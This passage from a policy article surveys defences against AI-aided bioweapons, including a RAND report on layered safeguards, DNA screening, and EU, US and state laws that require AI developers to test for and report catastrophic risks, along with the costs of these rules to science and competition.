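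Even 100 days would be too slow on its own. If infections doubled every four days, they would double 25 times in 100 days, growing about 33 million-fold, though the germ would run out of people to infect first. If masks, cleaner air and fewer contacts slowed the doubling time to 20 days, infections would grow only 32-fold, from 3,200 to about 100,000. Protective equipment comes first because a good mask works against almost any airborne germ, including one that AI has just designed.

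Legal powers to approve medicines quickly already exist, so the harder problems are making enough doses and getting masks to the people who keep hospitals, power stations and food deliveries running. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. A strong argument for this spending is that it is useful even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

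### Which defences stop which attackers

In August 2026 RAND published a report on combining such defences. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) covered it at the time, and *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) gave a longer account in October. Both articles describe the same report, so they are not independent evidence.

RAND considers only attacks at least about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic. It proposes nine defences of four kinds: restricting information, restricting materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers. It sorts attackers into six types, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state almost as advanced as the United States. A lone attacker with little training may fail if controls block the necessary information or materials, but a state programme can mostly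 get both, so other governments have to deter it.

RAND's claim is persuasive for those two cases, since states have their own laboratories and DNA machines and fear retaliation. It is less convincing for a rich group that wants mass death. According to ScholarPeer, the report treats well-funded groups as hard to block, but also says that ideologically driven ones are hard to deter. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, with better scientists, could be both hard to block and hard to deter. The best hope against such a group is probably to detect the plot, and to limit the damage if detection fails.

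RAND suggests pooling warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. A strange question and a strange DNA order might each look innocent, but together they could justify an investigation. However, an honest virologist is likely to trigger both warnings, which reduces the benefit of pooling them. Pooling would also require companies to share private information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

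Sherwood-Randall and colleagues rely more on resilience. They argue that an attacker is less likely to try if fast detection and treatment would make the attack fail. This could discourage a government that wants a military advantage, but it would do less to discourage a cult that, like Aum, ignores evidence that its weapon doesn't work. They also want better ways to trace a germ to its makers, since a state that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation.

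RAND acknowledges that several of its defences become weaker if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Some improvements could be made sooner. For example, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists enforcing the existing protections for materials and equipment as a priority.

### What the law asks of AI developers

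The EU has the most demanding law in force. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless the developer shows that the model should be exempt. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act calls these risks "systemic risks", but doesn't use the term in its banking sense. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to assess. Developers of open-weight models are excused from some paperwork but not from these duties.

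Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EU governments approved simpler AI rules in June. They delayed requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, which are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act does not say how much uplift is too much, so a lot depends on how companies and officials judge the tests.

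Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models through agreements with the companies.

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test models for misuse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (the newsletter Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

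| Proposal | Provision most relevant to misuse |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. This provision seems aimed at AI agents. It might not cover a case where a terrorist asks a model a question and acts on the answer.

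For now, federal policy depends on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could test the companies' safeguards, but a company that broke a voluntary promise might face no penalty beyond embarrassment. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for mandatory government review. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

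Some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, which is close to a legal test of uplift. Its provision on cyberattacks covers models that act without meaningful human oversight, so it appears not to cover a person who uses a model's advice to attack a bank. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

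### Costs to science, competition and trade

Researchers worry that these rules will slow useful work. Kevin Esvelt, who supports the new DNA policy, expects it to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Restricting biological data could also slow drug discovery. Steph Guerra, the lead author of the RAND report, told Owens that governments could pay for large new datasets while letting only legitimate scientists use the most dangerous parts. That would protect most research, but scientists at small or little-known institutions might have trouble proving they qualify.

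Zakaria and colleagues cite studies in Britain and the EU that found the benefits of DNA screening could outweigh its costs. These results depend on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one. One author also works for SecureDNA, which provides screening software. Even so, checking a DNA order costs little compared with a pandemic, so screening would be worthwhile even if it prevented few attacks.

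Another objection is that dangerous work will move abroad. Suppliers that skip screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery. Mehta and Hopkins reply that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to follow American rules. They estimate that this could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. The current policy may achieve less, because it does not require suppliers to screen their other customers. Zakaria and colleagues warn that very demanding standards could drive suppliers in poorer countries away from screening altogether, and propose starting with basic checks and cheap or subsidised software, then tightening the requirements.

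Regulation may protect big firms from competition, because they can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. A little suspicion is reasonable when large DNA companies ask for screening laws, though they also have a legitimate complaint about rivals who save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins suggest public standards and independent screening services, so that small suppliers needn't build their own systems. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest tax refunds or subsidies.

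AI laws often deal with this objection by exempting smaller developers. California's main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but a small company can still release a dangerous model, especially if it starts from a powerful open-weight model that someone else paid to train.
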